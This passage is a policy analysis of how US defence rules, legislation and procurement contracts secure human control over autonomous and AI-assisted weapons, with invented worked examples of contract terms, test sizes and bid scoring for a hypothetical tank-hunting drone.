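Research and field experiments need no senior review. Formal development starts at Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. The company has therefore made many choices about the design by the time senior officials first see it, and it may resist adding a control they find missing.

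Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review, although the design requirements still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, and that target equipment
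- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The defensive exemption covers the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, according to Breaking Defense. Patriot is the best-documented American case of human control failing, so the extra check does not apply to the kind of weapon that most clearly needs it. One argument for the exemption is that a base under missile attack has no time for a person to approve each shot. But allowing a weapon to target only equipment does not protect the people inside that equipment. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a Tornado and an F/A-18, killing their crews.

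The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the new exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles depends heavily on the word "defending". A robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-protection, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval of the design. The revision also exempts networked, supervised weapons that defend a base from another location. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, told the outlet that the revision made such weapons easier to develop.

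Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and no supervisor could see it. That seems to conflict with the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must be designed so that operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A programme office planning to rely on this exemption would be wise to resolve the apparent conflict first.

A military service can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether a weapon needs review. The 2023 revision of the directive created the group to give this advice. But the service that wants the weapon decides whether to ask, and is also responsible for submitting the weapon for approval. The directive calls for a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who had the final say.

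The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of one of the senior officials who take part in it. The design requirements still apply under a waiver, but the senior officials do not check whether the design meets them.

### What is known of the review in practice

In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet said this could mean that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or that officials had granted waivers. The most advanced projects were also still experiments, which the review doesn't cover. The Air Force's robotic wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ships were still experimental in 2023.

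The Pentagon has said less since then. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that the department could not comment on individual weapons, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) much the same answer that September. By March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing a lethal autonomous weapon.

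The public therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, changed a design or taken place at all. The prospect of review may still influence designers. A company might add an abort control to satisfy reviewers, or restrict a drone to semi-autonomous use to avoid review. Either change would be good for human control but would leave little public evidence.

Congress has since added reporting requirements. Under the fiscal 2024 defence authorization act, the yearly law that sets policy for the department, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of every waiver within 30 days, including the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected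 duration. This requirement, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also covers waivers under any later directive.

Waiver notices must be unclassified, though they can include a classified annex. They go to the committees, and the law does not require anyone to publish them. If a new directive exempted more weapons from the review, officials would need fewer waivers, and Congress would hear about fewer of the weapons that skipped it.

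### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also sets terms for AI suppliers. Before the order, the department had to reissue, update or cancel a directive only once every ten years.

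The memorandum instructs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is close to human control, except that a second machine could do the monitoring. The memorandum does not use the directive's phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only once, in a criticism of rival countries for disregarding it.

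The deadline was 3 September. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether or how the Pentagon has changed the directive. The defence committees may know more, because they are due notice.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could speed up fielding, shorten testing or reduce operators' ability to exercise judgment, and so lead to more deaths among US troops, allies and civilians. He also warned that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into killing people in a country that hosts US forces, hoping that the host would then expel those forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

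Horowitz, who had left government by then, told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive were less of a worry because the military would want reliable weapons anyway. That argument is fair for weapons that miss or malfunction but weaker for human control, because a weapon can reliably hit its target even when its operators have approved a bad one. Horowitz did support a law to protect the human role in decisions on the use of force.

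Outside experts also proposed changes to the definitions. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon clarify "specific target group". Its example is a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one or whether the commander's choice of target has lapsed. The 2023 text already rules out a very broad target class, although Just Security finds this unclear too. The scattered tanks are the harder case, which a designer could address by limiting how long each target selection stays valid.

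CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, which would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons to strike them. Under the present definition, officials tend to look at the drone, even though the decision to attack may come from a program that commands hundreds of drones. The proposal comes from analysts who want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so it is not a disguised ban. It would probably not have covered Maven at the time of the Minab strike if, as Anthropic's chief executive said, a person approved each target. The definition would still depend on the absence of a human, so it would exclude software whose human reviewers approve too many targets.

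Yearly reviews would make it easier to deal with such cases as they arise, but they could also cause trouble for designers. Major programmes are so slow that the policy could go through a dozen versions between a weapon's first specification and its first use. A programme office would then have good reason to write its own human-control requirements into the design early, because a later edition of the directive would not automatically remove them.

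### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee responded within days of the president's order. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act passed the committee in June by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported, the draft would put the directive's review process into law and list features that autonomous weapons must have:

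- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safes that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

This goes well beyond the directive. A way to intervene, which now defines only one category of weapon, would become a general requirement, and systems would have to keep records of target selection rather than meet a vague duty to be auditable. Investigators could use those records to find out what a system had recommended and why, which the public still doesn't know about Minab. Applied strictly, the list would also be a problem for the tank-hunting drone, because nobody can supervise it or take manual control while its radio is jammed. The Pentagon could argue that a preset time limit is a form of intervention, or decide not to buy such drones.

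The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still not explain in detail what it means. It adds a principle that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". But a commander can be held responsible for a strike that nobody could have stopped, so the list of features would do more for human control than the new principle.

The committee also wants a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are much more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. Reports that Patriot radars were showing false missiles might have warned other crews in March 2003. The testing duties in the draft would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department wants to cut by two-thirds.

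The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and from tracking or profiling people in the United States, and would ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would still allow the armed forces to use autonomous weapons. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

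Most of the language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Large parts also came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly (U.S. Senate, *S. 4682*, 2026). Kelly's provision would effectively override the president's order to rewrite the directive (Small Wars Journal, 2026), because the Pentagon cannot cancel a law by changing its own policy. Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton also secured a study of whether using AI makes troops lose essential skills. Such a loss would affect whether operators can take over when a machine fails.

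The House Armed Services Committee's shorter version passed that committee by 44 votes to 12. According to Liang, it would tell the Pentagon to update the directive itself and consider many of the same issues, with fewer specifics and more deference to the department. It also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Under the House approach, a later defence secretary could drop a design requirement without asking Congress. The Senate's approach would be harder to undo, but also harder to correct if a listed feature proved impractical.

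The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text dated 8 December, appears to be the compromise between the two chambers, because it provides for a joint explanatory statement. Its procurement and research titles include sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones, but none on human judgment or the senior review. The Senate's list may still be in another title, because Congress put the reporting rules on autonomous weapons in the 2025 and 2026 acts outside the procurement and research titles.

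## Do human-control requirements reach the contract?

Directive 3000.09 binds Pentagon officials, but the company that builds a weapon owes the government only what its contract states and what the law requires of any supplier. If the contract for the tank-hunting drone leaves out an abort command, the company can deliver a drone that nobody can call back, and the government will normally have to accept and pay for it.

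American courts have softened this rule a little. Since *G.L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), judges have sometimes read a missing clause into a federal contract because procurement regulations made it mandatory. The directive is an internal policy, not a contract clause, so a programme office that forgets to require human control can't count on a judge to add it. The office can ask for it later, but only a contracting officer can order the change, and the company can usually charge for the extra work.

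### From a need to an accepted product

A requirement passes through several documents on its way to the supplier. It starts as a capability need, in which a military service describes a job it can't yet do, such as stopping tanks beyond the range of its guns. If the service is buying a drone to do that job, the specification turns the need into properties of the drone, such as how far it flies and how fast it obeys an abort command. The statement of work lists the tasks the company must carry out, including trials with crews. A list of deliverables names the reports and data the company must hand over with the drone. In the acceptance test, the government checks the drone against the specification before taking ownership.

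Officials can fail to secure human control at any of these steps. If the specification sets a two-second limit for aborting but the statement of work doesn't include crew trials, the company can show compliance in a bench test with an engineer who knows when the command is coming. If the deliverables leave out the test logs, the government learns that the drone passed but can't see how close it came to failing.

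In November 2025 the Pentagon replaced its 1993 manual on data that contractors prepare. According to AFACPO, a website that follows acquisition policy, the new manual covers how officials order, inspect, accept and protect such data. A programme office can therefore use the new procedure to get logs of operators' decisions, but it must first recognise that it needs them.

The way the services set requirements has also changed. Under the old system, known as JCIDS, they had to consider human systems integration. According to a Department of Defense (2023) briefing, this discipline fed into two "key performance parameters", the properties a system most needs to have. These were force protection and survivability, which are both mainly about keeping one's own troops alive. An operator's ability to stop a weapon from killing someone else was left to be considered among the system's other attributes.

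The Joint Force Requirements Process replaced JCIDS on 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. AFACPO says the new process focuses on problems that several services share and on the needs of combatant commands. That could help human control if a command reports that its staff can't keep up with a targeting aid. But a programme office shouldn't assume that the new process keeps the JCIDS prompt to consider operators.

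### Would the official guidance prompt anyone to ask?

Lugo and Davis found that instructions on human oversight are outside the core paperwork for buying software by comparing two hypothetical purchases. One was a targeting system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, then recommends targets to a person who makes the final decision. It runs on computers near the front, where connections are unreliable. The other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions, and a planner checks each route.

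They took both purchases through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway. Because all buyers have to adapt general guidance to their own case, they used the flight planner as a control to show which gaps were due to AI. For each of five concerns, they assessed whether the guidance was clear enough for a programme office to act on. They rated it "explicit" if it contained a direct instruction, such as a named duty or a required piece of content, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague for different offices to apply consistently, and "absent" if it contained nothing useful.

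| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | What the guidance lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific advice in the core testing documents |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Upkeep after fielding | Partial | Thresholds for retraining or renewed approval |
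| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or a decision gate |

A decision gate is a point that a programme can't pass until an official is satisfied about a particular matter. The pathway requires strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support before development begins, but it doesn't require an oversight plan. It also has no fixed way to check that the design gives people meaningful oversight. A manager could complete every mandatory step and still field the targeting system without written limits on its use or a technical way to override it.

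The general guidance was adequate for the flight planner, because a planner can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures. The operator of the targeting system has a harder job, which includes noticing when the software can no longer handle the conditions. This fits the experiments on automation bias, in which people rejected bad advice much more often when they had their own evidence to check it against.

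The gap in traceability also affects human control. If an operator approves a false target, investigators need to know which version of the model recommended it and what data that version was trained on. Otherwise they may be unable to tell a poor design from a cyberattack or corrupted training data, and may blame the operator.

One of the two researchers, who has worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings alone, so there is no measure of whether a second expert would have agreed. The line between "explicit" and "partial" is also debatable. The guidance on testing and the guidance on human oversight both depend on supplementary documents, but the researcher rated testing "explicit" and oversight "partial" because the testing documents are more specific. A stricter rater could have rated both "partial".

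They also left Directive 3000.09 out of the documents they collected. That makes little difference for software that only recommends targets, which the directive mostly doesn't cover, but it means the ratings don't apply to autonomous weapons. They discuss oversight mainly in terms of ethical principles and the responsible-AI strategy, and say little about the older engineering rules for designing equipment around people, which could fill some of the gap.

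### The engineering standards

The main rule for officials is Instruction 5000.95 on human systems integration, issued in April 2022. It was still on the official list of policies, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, in September 2026. The discipline covers seven subjects:

- human factors engineering
- manpower
- personnel
- training
- safety and occupational health
- force protection and survivability
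- habitability

According to the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page, the goal of human systems integration is to get the best total performance from people and equipment while keeping the cost of ownership down. Human control usually serves that goal because it can help prevent failures such as hitting friendly aircraft. But a compulsory pause before firing slows a crew down, so a specialist pursuing the same goal could recommend removing it.

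The instruction does not bind contractors, but *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, does if the contract cites it. It sets out the work contractors should do from design to disposal, and numbers each "shall" statement so that a programme office can choose which ones to apply. The choice is sensible because a field radio doesn't need the same studies as a targeting aid, but it also lets a hurried office leave out the crew trials.

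Two older military standards deal more closely with the operator's equipment. MIL-STD-1472 contains design criteria, such as how legible a display must be and where to put controls, so it belongs in the specification. MIL-STD-46855 describes the work a contractor should do to analyse and test operators' tasks, so it belongs in the statement of work. If a contract cites only MIL-STD-1472, the contractor could deliver a legible screen without ever studying what the operator has to do with it.

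A briefing by MITRE (2015), a non-profit research organisation, listed revision G of MIL-STD-1472 and revision A of MIL-STD-46855. Revision H of MIL-STD-1472 followed in 2020. Under SAE International's *SAE6906 Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2019), contractors should use the latest version of each standard unless the contract names a particular one. In a long programme, a contract that names an old version can therefore hold the supplier to out-of-date criteria for years.

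MITRE's briefing presented the number of policies, standards and guides on the subject as a challenge. A programme office is more likely to be unsure which standard to cite than to find none. Citing a standard also does not guarantee human control. An abort switch can satisfy every rule on size, labelling and reach even if the operator has only three seconds to use it. Hawley found a similar problem in the old Patriot assessments.

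The Pentagon published a Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023 to help project teams apply its ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin report that the 2022 strategy behind it also called for "standard AI contract language" on independent testing, continued monitoring, and what the supplier must do if the military can't use a product in line with the principles. Standard language could achieve more than a toolkit because contracting officers can paste it into a contract.

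The documents that Lugo and Davis collected in November 2025 contain no such standard language. They include the toolkit as supplementary guidance, so a supplier has to follow it only if a contract requires it. It is unclear how many programme offices still use it. In January 2026 the defense secretary ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force, which gave those offices little encouragement to add optional steps.

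### Can a nominal human check lower the safety standard?

The Pentagon's system safety standard is more demanding and links the amount of checking to how much control the software has. The 2012 edition, *MIL-STD-882E*, added techniques for software safety. The version in force is Change 1, from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A 2024 briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association reported that a review had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition was possible.

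If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to ANSI's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. A programme office that wants a particular hazard analysis has to name that analysis in the contract.

Engineers can't estimate software failures the way they estimate when a bearing will wear out. Instead, they consider how bad the harm could be and how much control the software has over the hardware, as the software-testing company LDRA explains. According to an NDIA briefing, they start with an identified hazard, put the software in a control category, and combine that category with the severity of the harm. The result is a criticality index, which sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran,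 2022) points out that software with more control takes more effort to assure.

The table gives the index for the two most severe kinds of harm. A lower number means more work.

| Control category | Potentially fatal harm | Severe injury |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: the software acts and nobody can safely intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous: the software acts, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 |
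| Redundant fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the command, and there are independent safeguards | 2 | 3 |
| Influential: the software gives an operator information for a decision | 3 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing.

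Suppose a company builds software that picks targets and fires by itself. The harm could be fatal, so the index is 1. Adding a supervisor with a cancel button might move the software to the semi-autonomous category, but the index would stay at 1. If the software instead waits for an operator's approval, the company could argue for the redundant category and skip the code analysis. If the company describes the software as only advising the operator, it could argue for the influential category and skip the design analysis too.

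A human check can therefore lower the level of assurance the standard requires, even if the human approves nearly everything. This is a mistake for a targeting aid, because the drone experiment showed how little protection a person's approval can give.

A careful safety engineer could reasonably refuse the lower category. The redundant category requires independent safeguards, and an operator who sees only the software's own recommendation isn't independent of it. The influential category is for software whose information doesn't require the operator to act to prevent an accident, but an operator has to reject a false target recommendation to prevent one. Read strictly, a nominal check doesn't count under the standard. But the categories describe the design, so the company doesn't have to show how many errors real operators catch.

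The programme office could close this loophole with one sentence in the contract allowing the company to claim a lower category for a human check only if operators in trials catch nine of ten planted errors. The office must also ensure that "operator approves a false target" is listed as a hazard, since the calculation starts from the listed hazards. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) offers guidance on the safety work itself.

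### A worked requirement

The table shows the aim "operators can stop an attack" written as contract terms for the tank-hunting drone. The drone, the wording and the numbers are invented.

| Part of the contract | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Capability need | An operator can stop an attack after launch while the radio link works |
| Time limit for the drone | It turns away from the target within 2 seconds of the abort command |
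| Time limit for drone and operator together | It turns away within 10 seconds of a reason to stop appearing on the screen |
| Success rate | At least 95% for each time limit, shown with 90% confidence |
| Workload | The operator supervises four drones and answers radio calls, over a link that loses a tenth of its data |
| Test method | Eleven trained soldiers do seven runs each with a reason to stop, mixed with twice as many runs without one; each time limit allows one failure in the 77 runs |
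| Limit on needless aborts | Operators stop no more than 5% of sound attacks |
| Deliverables | Logs and screen recordings of every run, the simulator, the test scripts and a report |

The contract needs two time limits because the company controls only part of the result. It can make the drone obey within two seconds, but whether a soldier notices a school bus in time depends on the screen, the workload and the training. The Army usually provides the training, so a company that fails the ten-second test will blame the Army's course. Both sides should approve the course before the trials start. This would also give the Army a contractual reason to fix poor training, a reason Patriot's testers never had.

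A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. If a bus comes into view when the drone is less than 300 metres away, the contract doesn't guarantee that anyone can save the bus. The commander needs to know this before choosing to use the drone near a road.

The soldiers must not know which runs contain a reason to stop, because people who expect an emergency react faster. The limit on needless aborts prevents an operator from passing by calling off every attack.

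The number of runs comes from a short calculation. A ten-run test that allowed one failure would be cheap, but a drone that obeyed only 70% of abort commands would pass it about 15% of the time. If the true success rate is 95%, the chance of at most one failure in n runs is:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The test needs at least 77 runs for a drone that misses the required success rate to have less than a 10% chance of passing. If the contract allowed no failures, 45 runs would be enough.

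Even a drone with a true success rate of 99% would fail the test about 18% of the time. A bidder would have to build a better drone, ask for more runs, or raise the price to cover the risk. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they aren't quite, because one slow soldier could cause several failures. Having more soldiers do fewer runs each would reduce this problem.

None of this covers a drone whose radio the enemy is jamming. The contract needs separate limits on where and for how long such a drone may operate, and a separate test of those limits.

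### Passing the duty to subcontractors

The government has no direct contract with the subcontractors, so it normally can't enforce the two-second abort limit against them. The prime contractor has to divide the two seconds among its subcontracts. In the invented example, the ground station might get 0.3 seconds, the radio 0.7, the flight computer 0.2 and the drone's steering 0.8.

Those figures have to be maximums. If the radio company promises only an average delay of 0.7 seconds, many commands will take longer, and the drone could miss its limit even if every subcontractor has kept its promise. The prime contractor would still be liable to the government, but it might have no claim against the radio company. It would then have to pay for a better radio itself or ask the programme office to relax the limit.

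Rights to data must pass down the chain as well. The prime contractor can't hand over logs from the targeting software if the subcontractor that wrote it has kept them, so the subcontract has to cover logs, test access and records of each software version before the work starts. Citing SAE International's 2019 standard would help with the work on operators, because it covers subcontractors as well as the prime contractor. A programme office that relied on it would still have to check the subcontracts, or ask the prime contractor to show that each one contains the duty.

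Weapon contracts are seldom public in full, so outsiders can't count how many include a human-control requirement or pass it down to subcontractors. Lugo and Davis recommend comparing the official guidance with real contracts and invitations to bid. That would be the most direct way to find out, and the Pentagon could allow it without publishing the contracts.

### Fixed requirements and changing software

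Goussac and Boulanin argue that governments can use procurement to turn promises about responsible military AI into duties. Many of the design choices that determine how people can use a system are made during the purchase. Suppliers want to know what the customer expects, and legal reviews and independent tests happen around the same time. The researchers want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing procedures. They also want buyers to question whether they need a system at all, and to remain able to test a supplier's claims themselves.

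The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by the lead counsel of a defence technology company, makes a similar case. It proposes making compliance with the laws of war a condition of bidding and giving credit for extras such as traceability. The supplier would also have to accept repeated legal reviews, and make any changes they require, for as long as the contract lasts. The proposal is notable because it would bind the author's own industry, although a company that already invests in compliance would benefit from such rules.

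The main objection is that a specification describes a finished product, while AI software keeps changing. Traditional military buying moves through fixed stages and assumes that the need stays the same. Software engineers were criticising that approach by the 1980s, when Barry Boehm proposed developing programs in repeated cycles. According to Goussac and Boulanin, representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Those companies gain from looser rules, but they are right about the timelines. Goussac and Boulanin accept that static requirements fit badly with changing systems and leave the solution to further work.

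The objection is strong against a requirement that fixes a design, such as a red abort button in the lower left corner, because crews might be using voice commands within two years. It is much weaker against a requirement that fixes a result. The ten-second limit applies equally well to a button, a voice command or a method not yet invented, so it can stay the same even if the company changes its software every week.

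Repeating the test is harder, because nobody can assemble eleven soldiers for 231 runs every week. The contract could require an automatic check of the two-second limit for each software release, and new crew trials only when an update changes the screen, the software that recommends targets or the number of drones per operator. The need for new trials is easy to miss when the recommendation software changes. An update that makes the recommendations more accurate may leave the abort function untouched, but operators may then check the recommendations less carefully.

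Without written triggers, a programme team may treat a major change to the model as an ordinary software update. Lugo and Davis call this "procedural flattening". The risk is greater when the supplier provides AI as a service and can install updates remotely. The contract should then bar the supplier from sending an update to crews until the government has accepted it, and should let the government restore the previous version.

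In a war, that rule could leave crews with software the enemy has already learned to defeat. Ukraine's experience suggests that an advantage from AI can disappear within months. As a compromise, a named commander could accept an untested update for a fixed period, such as 14 days, with a record of the decision. The supplier would still have to complete the tests, and the software would revert automatically to the old version if the update had not passed them by then.

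## What do contractors and programme offices gain or lose by building in human control?

A contract can require a company to deliver an abort command that works within two seconds, but only if someone wants that clause enough to write it, pay for it and check that it is met. The company wants to win the contract and make a profit, while programme officials want the system delivered on time and within budget. Human control can help both meet these goals, but its costs come early and fall on a particular budget, and its main benefit is preventing accidents, which is hard to observe.

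### What the buyer cannot see

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) who knows more about the work and has different aims. Two US officers, Miller and Clift, apply the idea to the Pentagon's largest purchases in *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (2025). A bidder knows better than the government how mature its design is and what it will cost, and officials can't watch every engineering decision after the contract is awarded. A company can then comply fully with its contract and still put the delivery date ahead of a mature design.

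Human control is unusually hard for a buyer to observe. Officials can measure a drone's range by flying it until the battery runs out, but to learn how often operators catch a false target, they need crews, planted errors and a record of what each operator saw. A company that has skipped this work can still give a smooth demonstration, perhaps a smoother one because its operator doesn't pause to check targets.

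In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from technology companies, turned the department's ethical principles for AI into guidelines and gave suppliers worksheets to fill in. The unit reviewed the results a year later, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, which wants tighter rules. Suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department lacked the staff and tools to check the answers, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025. This is only one office's experience, but it fits the theory closely.

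The defence department has also lost technical staff and come to depend on contractors for design advice and risk assessments, according to a 2011 history of defence buying by Fox, cited by Miller and Clift. A company may therefore help define the standard that officials later use to judge its product. Within government, engineers, lawyers, testers and contracting officers have their own priorities, and the economist Ron Smith, in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, describes governments as "made up of warring tribes". He says reforms rarely solve the problem because of the difficulty of the task and the incentives of everyone involved.

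### How the better design loses

Suppose two companies bid to supply the tank-hunting drone. Bidder B has added a better camera and a second radio, which make its drone heavier and more expensive, and has spent three months on trials with crews. The figures are invented.

| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 million | $110 million |
| Range | 50 km | 45 km |
| First delivery | 12 months | 15 months |
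| False targets that operators catch | 60% | 90% |

On each measure, the buyer gives the better bid 100 points and the other a proportionate score. Price counts for 50% of the total, range for 30% and delivery for 20%. US military buyers usually rate bids in words, such as "good" or "acceptable", but points make the trade-off easier to see.

If nobody scores human control, A gets 100 points and B gets 88.5. Now let human control count for a share *w* of the total, and shrink the other weights to make room. A scores 60/90 of the available points on control, or 66.7, so the totals are:

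A = 100 − 33.3*w*

B = 88.5 + 11.5*w*

B wins only if *w* is more than about 0.26.

| How the buyer treats human control | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 100 | 88.5 | A |
| Gives it 10% of the score | 96.7 | 89.6 | A |
| Gives it 30% of the score | 90.0 | 91.9 | B |
| Excludes bids below 85% of false targets caught | Excluded | Eligible | B |

A 10% weight for human control doesn't change the result, though it might look like a serious commitment in a press release. Raising the weight to 26% would require the people who care most about price, range and speed to each give up about a quarter of their influence.

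The choice of measure matters as much as the weight. A's operators miss 40% of false targets and B's miss 10%, so A's crews make four times as many mistakes. If the buyer scores the same trial results by mistakes instead of catches, A gets only 25 points for control, and B wins once control counts for more than about 13%.

Without trials, giving human control more weight in the scoring doesn't help. Both companies will write that operators "retain full control" and get 100 points for it, so A will win on the other criteria even if control counts for 90% of the score.

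A pass-fail threshold is simpler and protects human control from being traded for range, but it gives bidders no reason to exceed the minimum. A third company that offers 86%, a lower price than B and a longer range would beat B easily. The buyer therefore has to set the threshold at a level it would accept in service, and award extra points above it if more control is worth paying for.

Chance also affects the result. If the trial includes 40 planted errors and operators must catch 34, B's design would fail about one time in ten even though its true catch rate is 90%. This assumes each catch is independent. B can ask for a longer trial, charge for the risk or decide not to bid.

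### How the type of contract changes the incentive

Suppose the company wins the contract and then finds that crews miss too many false targets. A new screen and another round of trials would cost $1 million, and the contract requires neither. The table shows who would pay. The 20% share is invented but ordinary.

| Contract | How the company earns money | What the extra $1 million does to the company |
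|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | The government repays approved costs and adds a set fee | Nothing, if officials approve the work |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee | The fee shrinks when costs exceed a target | Takes $200,000 from its fee, if it bears 20% of overruns |
| Fixed-price | The government pays one agreed price | Takes the full $1 million from its profit |
| Prototype agreement | The government pays for a demonstration and may order more | Pays off if the demonstration tests control |
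| Subscription | The government pays regularly for access | Pays off if users would otherwise leave |

A cost-plus contract seems best for human control because the company can admit a problem without bearing the cost of fixing it, although the company can also bill for studies that nobody uses. Miller and Clift warn that a company with no cost risk may spend in ways that suit its own overheads and staffing.

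Fixed-price contracts discourage waste, but they work badly when a design is still changing. Boeing lost about $7 billion on its KC-46 tanker aircraft and has stopped bidding for fixed-price development work, and L3Harris refuses such work when the specifications are unsettled. When a price is fixed too early, contractors may renegotiate, put off expensive tasks or do the minimum, according to government audits that Miller and Clift cite. Trials with crews are an obvious thing to cut if the contract doesn't require them. But if the contract includes a requirement that will be tested, a fixed price favours the buyer, because the company has to pay for its own failures.

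Miller and Clift propose a contract that rewards companies for honest cost estimates. They tested it with theory and simulated numbers, not real suppliers, and leave applying it to performance and schedule for later research. A company could therefore earn the reward for an honest estimate even if operators struggle to stop the drone it builds.

Spending on other transaction agreements, a contract form used for prototypes that falls outside most federal procurement rules, rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub report. In principle, these agreements are well suited to building in human control because officials can watch soldiers use a design before committing to it, though officials still have to decide what to look for.

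The Army used such an agreement for an augmented reality headset from Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion. In 2022 the department's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using it. In 2023, when the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, a congressman said that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. Like comfort, human control depends on the user, and a buyer can easily leave either out of a test plan.

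Subscriptions give the supplier a continuing reason to keep customers happy, but its incentives may also depend on how it charges. A supplier that charges for each query or image loses money when a screen makes operators slow down, while one that charges a flat fee does not. This is an inference from how the fees work, and there is little public evidence on whether such fees have influenced a military design.

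### Who owns the operator's screen

Companies pay for some military research themselves, often before any official has asked for the product. This lets them try ideas that no requirement mentions, including better controls. It also affects what the government can do with the result. Under US defence rules, broadly:

| Who paid for the development | What the government may usually do with the software |
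|---|---|
| The government | Use it, change it and share it with anyone |
| Both | Share it with other companies for government work |
| The company | Use it, but not hand it to a competitor without permission |
| The company, for a commercial product | Whatever the licence allows |

A company can recover some of its own research spending through the overheads it charges on government contracts. The rules still treat that research as privately funded, so taxpayers may help pay for a screen that the government has no right to change.

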